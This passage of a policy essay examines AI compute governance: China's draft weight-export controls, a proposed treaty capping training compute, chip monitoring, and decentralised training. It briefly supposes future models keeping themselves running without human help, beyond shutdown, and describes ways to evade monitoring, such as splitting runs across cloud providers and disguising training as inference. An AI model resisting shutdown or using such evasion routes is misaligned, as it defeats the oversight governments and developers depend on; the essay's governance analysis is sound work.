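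Nine days before Xi's speech, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their best models, including a possible ban on public release (cited in The Wire China, 2026). *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), published in August, describes an emerging system in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. This resembles the European proposal, except that the government would make the decisions and would treat protecting the state as part of security.

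On 16 October, China published draft export controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that had used at least 10^26 calculations in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, covering models that were trained on "important data" and also meet the size or ranking test. Under either reading, the draft also covers private training code and unpublished checkpoints, which a government can still control after a model's weights are released.

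The thresholds are easy to state but might miss dangerous models. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the computing threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Only four, including K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters. A company could build a model just below that size, although the ranking test might still cover it because the test is vague enough to catch many models.

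The draft would not necessarily stop open releases. It excludes technology that is already public, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Exports that support open-source development would get automatic licences, so companies could proceed once they had registered. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreign customers could also keep using hosted Chinese models. The ministry was taking comments until 15 November, but a temporary registration requirement took effect at once. It is unclear whether publishing weights for everyone triggers that requirement. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, which suggests that the new rules had not yet made open releases much harder.

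In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the draft as a sign that Beijing is keeping the supply open while making clear it can cut it off. If automatic licences became discretionary, officials could hold back a dangerous research agent, or a harmless model they preferred to keep from foreign competitors.

Even joint action by the United States and China would leave developers elsewhere free to publish. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that Mistral, the leading European developer, is 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese systems on standard benchmarks. If neither country allowed the release of a new research agent, an open equivalent from Europe might appear up to a year later. An equivalent could appear sooner if someone else trained K3 further, as Moonshot did to make K3.1 Pro.

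## Monitoring chips when models can no longer be withdrawn

Nobody can collect all the copies of a published model, but every copy needs chips to run, and training a stronger successor takes far more of them. A government might therefore try to control the chips. One of the most detailed plans for doing so comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation whose researchers fear that superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every mental task) could cause human extinction.

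*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. Nine months later, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examined what could make such a treaty unworkable. Barnett helped write the draft, so his paper is not an independent review, but most of it concerns ways the plan could fail.

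### The proposed agreement, step by step

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that ran it. Each member country would first have to register, within 120 days, every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would look for these clusters using sales records, electricity use, inspections and reports from whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because few companies make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

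Owners would then have to keep these clusters in declared facilities that inspectors could reach quickly. A large data centre could stay where it was and remain privately owned. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a larger centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The treaty would also limit the number of calculations anyone could use to train a model.

| Type of training | Rule |
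|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 calculations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must approve; only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of a model that already exists, above 10^23 | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 calculations to train V3, and by October 2026 the largest Chinese model had probably used around twenty times the cap. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

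The treaty would set a lower limit for existing models because nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already published. It would try only to prevent large modifications to them, and would miss small ones. For example, retraining Kimi K3 on 3 billion tokens, which might be enough to restore knowledge that a developer had filtered out, would take about 2 × 10^21 calculations, a fifth of the amount that requires a report.

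Inspectors would check that declared chips were doing only permitted work. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun a declared job to see whether it gave the same result. If they could not verify what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off, and inspectors would confirm that it stayed off.

Finally, the treaty would restrict research that makes general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, helps people train them outside monitored facilities, or improves AI chips. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. To enforce the restrictions, governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some companies.

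### Why training is easier to control than use

A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The training site is hard to hide because of its size and electricity demand, whereas a single server running the model could be in almost any office. Scher and colleagues therefore concentrate on training and would let people keep running existing models. They argue that, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much just by running.

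A year later that was harder to maintain, because Claude was involved in most of Anthropic's research and K3 had helped to build itself. A model that can do AI research makes progress whenever someone runs it. It can look for better training methods in small experiments, well below any cap, and those methods may then work on larger models. The improvements that Karpathy's agent found in small experiments also worked on larger models.

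Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially speed up the development of harmful AI, or if someone could modify it to do so. Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor inference too, by detecting forbidden work or by verifying that chips ran only approved models. They would also have to find much smaller clusters. The treaty's memory limit happens to exclude the full K3 from undeclared clusters, but a compressed copy needs less than half the permitted memory.

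A government could hardly expect a foreign rival to believe that every copy of a model had been deleted. Training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves earlier versions, and a thief or the developer itself could keep a copy on a disk. Even OpenAI at first overlooked a version of its own research model in July. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

### Which losses governments could reverse

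Barnett sorts fifteen developments that would weaken a government's ability to restrain AI by how easily anyone could reverse them.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new approaches to AI, including getting more ability from longer inference; creation of a dangerous model; its release; release of a model that can operate without people |
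| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training across scattered sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspection; weak deterrence and enforcement |

The first row lists knowledge and software, which people can copy easily. The last row depends mostly on decisions that can be reversed, since a government that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year. Hardware falls in between because a determined government could find hidden chips, though Barnett adds that very widespread ownership might be irreversible in practice. He based the ranking on judgement rather than measurements, but it suggests that a government with limited time should worry more about which models and methods become public than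 about winning every political argument now.

### How quickly a fixed cap loses force

Suppose someone trains a model for a year on 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored. Each chip can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 calculations per second at low numerical precision. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses 50% of this capacity, because chips spend time waiting for data. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the total is

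16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 31.5 million ≈ 5 × 10^23 calculations.

A year-long run on 16 chips would use half the computation the cap allows, so an illegal run would take about two years. But the cap limits the number of calculations, and better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer of them. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how much computation it would have taken, when the treaty started, to match a year-long run on the same 16 chips.

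| Start of the run | Methods improve 3 times a year | Methods improve 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| When the treaty begins | 5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 |
| One year later | 1.5 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Two years later | 4.5 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^27 |

At the slower rate, a run that started eight months into the treaty could produce a model as capable as one trained at the cap on the first day. At the faster rate, the run could start after two months. One year into the treaty, at the faster rate, the small cluster would have the equivalent of more than the 2.1 × 10^25 calculations that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists as an estimate for GPT-4.

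The members could lower the cap and shrink the permitted cluster to keep up with progress. If progress were threefold a year, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. If it were sixtyfold, the limit would be about a quarter of one chip after a year. Scher and colleagues recognise that if progress continued, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

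The calculation probably overstates what a small cluster could do. Its limited memory restricts model size, some improvements may help only larger runs, and sixtyfold progress is unlikely to continue for years. But even the slower rate makes a fixed cap ineffective within the first year. Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

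This is why they want to restrict research as well as chips. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so governments might be able to keep track of them. Automated AI research systems undermine that plan, because a secret project could run agents instead of recruiting well-known scientists. Agents could also make the cap obsolete sooner. If they did two years of research in one, methods would improve ninefold a year instead of threefold. A run on the small cluster could then match the original cap if it started about four months into the treaty.

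### Training across scattered computers

The treaty also assumes that training a powerful model requires many chips in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe two ways this may change. In distributed training, one organisation spreads a run across several data centres. Large companies already do this to get around local limits on electricity, and a regulator can still hold the company responsible. In decentralised training, which is harder to govern, many participants contribute hardware with no central organisation in charge.

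Both depend on reducing communication between sites. Normally each site has its own copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step, the sites exchange and combine their changes to keep the copies identical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years over ordinary home connections.

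The DiLoCo training method lets each site take up to 500 steps alone before combining its changes with the others', which cuts communication by a factor of up to 500. Developers can reduce communication further by rounding the numbers and sending only the largest changes, saving the rest for a later exchange. The main drawback is that the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Moving from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing power.

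The largest published run of this type that Rahman found produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights, using 4.8 × 10^23 calculations. That is about as much computation as the small cluster in the example would do in a year, and nearly half the treaty's cap. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, about 20 participants each ran a server with eight B200 chips, and nobody needed permission to join. The newsletter compares the resulting model to a standard language model from 2023 or 2024.

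Epoch AI found that the computation used in decentralised training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, but in December 2025 was still roughly a thousandth of that used in frontier training. It thinks decentralised runs are unlikely to catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. But the treaty's cap is far below the frontier, so these runs could exceed it without catching up. Epoch AI also considers a network with the peak computing power of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. Such a network could perform about 2 × 10^25 calculations in 100 days, twenty times the cap. Kryś and colleagues caution that Folding@home's computing power does not translate directly to AI, because the calculations are so different.

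Rahman, who works at the same institute as Scher and Barnett, concludes that a well-funded developer could exceed every current or proposed training threshold without using any cluster large enough to trigger registration. He recommends a chip registry, limits on memory as well as speed, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, but thinks monitoring internet traffic would probably fail. His figures come from a simulation that extrapolates well beyond any published experiment, so his general finding is more reliable than his cost estimates.

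Some developers welcome the loss of control over computing power. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents a protocol designed to let networks of small participants train capable models, as an alternative to training by a few companies with huge data centres.

### Losing the point at which to stop

OpenAI could stop its agents in July because they ran on its own systems. When a model has been published, a government can still order the cloud company or the owner of the servers to stop running it. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralised network might leave nobody to receive such an order. Computers would coordinate directly with one another, and new ones could join without approval. If some dropped out, the others would reorganise and carry on.

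No training network had fully achieved this by mid-2025, although several companies were trying. Developers were also working on decentralised inference, which matters more for a research agent that already exists. An authority could seize some of the machines and prosecute their owners, but that might only slow the agent down. Kryś and colleagues report that people building these networks knew there was no off switch and had found no clear solution. Future models might also be able to keep themselves running without human help, which would make them even harder to shut down.

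But decentralised networks still need chips, and gathering enough of them is expensive. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to remain useful and the largest companies to keep their lead.

### The state of the monitoring tools

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably already locate data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. Epoch AI put the world's stock at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. If governments lost track of even 1% of those, the missing chips could perform nearly 5,000 times the treaty's cap in a year, under the worked example's assumptions.

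Future chips could report their location. A trusted server would send a chip a coded challenge and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would prove the chip was near the server. Barnett wants new chips to work only while such a mechanism is active, but this requirement would not help with chips already sold.

Checking what chips are doing is harder. Training usually needs faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could limit those connections. But reinforcement learning makes the difference less clear because the model spends much of its training producing answers to be scored. Epoch AI describes a decentralised run, INTELLECT-2, in which the machines producing answers used four times as much computing power as those updating the weights. An inspector looking only at the larger group might mistake it for ordinary use. Even a perfect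 test for training would not show whether a running agent was improving a database or a training method. Anthropic faced the same difficulty in restricting research on Fable 5.

In August 2026, Barnett wrote that tools for monitoring workloads had not yet advanced beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and would need to withstand attacks by governments. Scher and colleagues had estimated in 2025 that secure mechanisms built into chips would take another two to five years to develop. Manufacturers would then need time to produce new chips, or owners would need time to modify old ones.

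Cloud companies could help by checking who their customers are and what they do with rented chips. As of mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues thought work on both was moving too slowly to stop customers from splitting a large training run among several providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this tactic to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering reports. Each provider might see only an ordinary job, so detecting the full run would require companies to share customer information with competitors or a regulator.

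Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent instead. That would keep chips in places governments could monitor. It would also weaken one of the main attractions of open models, because a university could no longer easily run K3 on its own machines.

### Objections and replies

Under the treaty, officials would inspect private data centres and monitor researchers' employment. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal limits and oversight by several countries. They argue that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a much greater danger to freedom. This argument is weaker for anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming, because they would see the treaty as a definite loss of privacy in exchange for protection against an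 unlikely threat.

The treaty would also concentrate power in Washington and Beijing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identified centralised control as a danger of governing AI through chips. Under the draft, countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips from members. Members could keep using their chips and existing models, which gives other countries a reason to join, but they would depend on decisions that two governments can veto. Many countries might hesitate to accept that after the United States cut off Fable 5's customers around the world in June. Kryś and colleagues see decentralised AI as a possible check on concentrated power, so suppressing it could remove that check.

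A treaty cannot work unless the important states join, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree in 2025. A year later the two governments had agreed only to hold talks and set up a channel for incidents. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. That precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because missiles have few civilian uses, whereas companies and armies use AI chips for work they want to keep secret. Against a country that refused to stop, the draft allows sanctions and, if those failed, action to disrupt its AI development. Members might hesitate to attack a data centre, because doing so could start a war.

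The immaturity of verification methods is a weaker objection to switching chips off, because inspectors can confirm that a chip has no power. But switching chips off would end their legitimate uses, and losing those uses would make governments less willing to join. A critic named Mueller makes the more radical objection that AI is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the strongest sceptical position and warns that frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade. For now, Mueller's argument is overstated, since frontier training still needs specialised chips from a handful of factories. It would become much stronger if efficiency kept improving, because a treaty whose limits started at 16 expensive chips might eventually cover ordinary computers.

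Barnett argues against waiting for clearer evidence of danger before restricting anything. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or what a new model will be able to do, so he expects no clear warning at the point of no return. Taken alone, that argument could justify almost any early restriction, but his immediate recommendations are much milder than the treaty. They include finding large stocks of chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated, developing monitoring tools, requiring AI companies to report on their models' abilities, and sharing information with rival governments. These steps would let a government see which organisations had enough hardware to run thousands of research agents on K3, without taking the model away from anyone.
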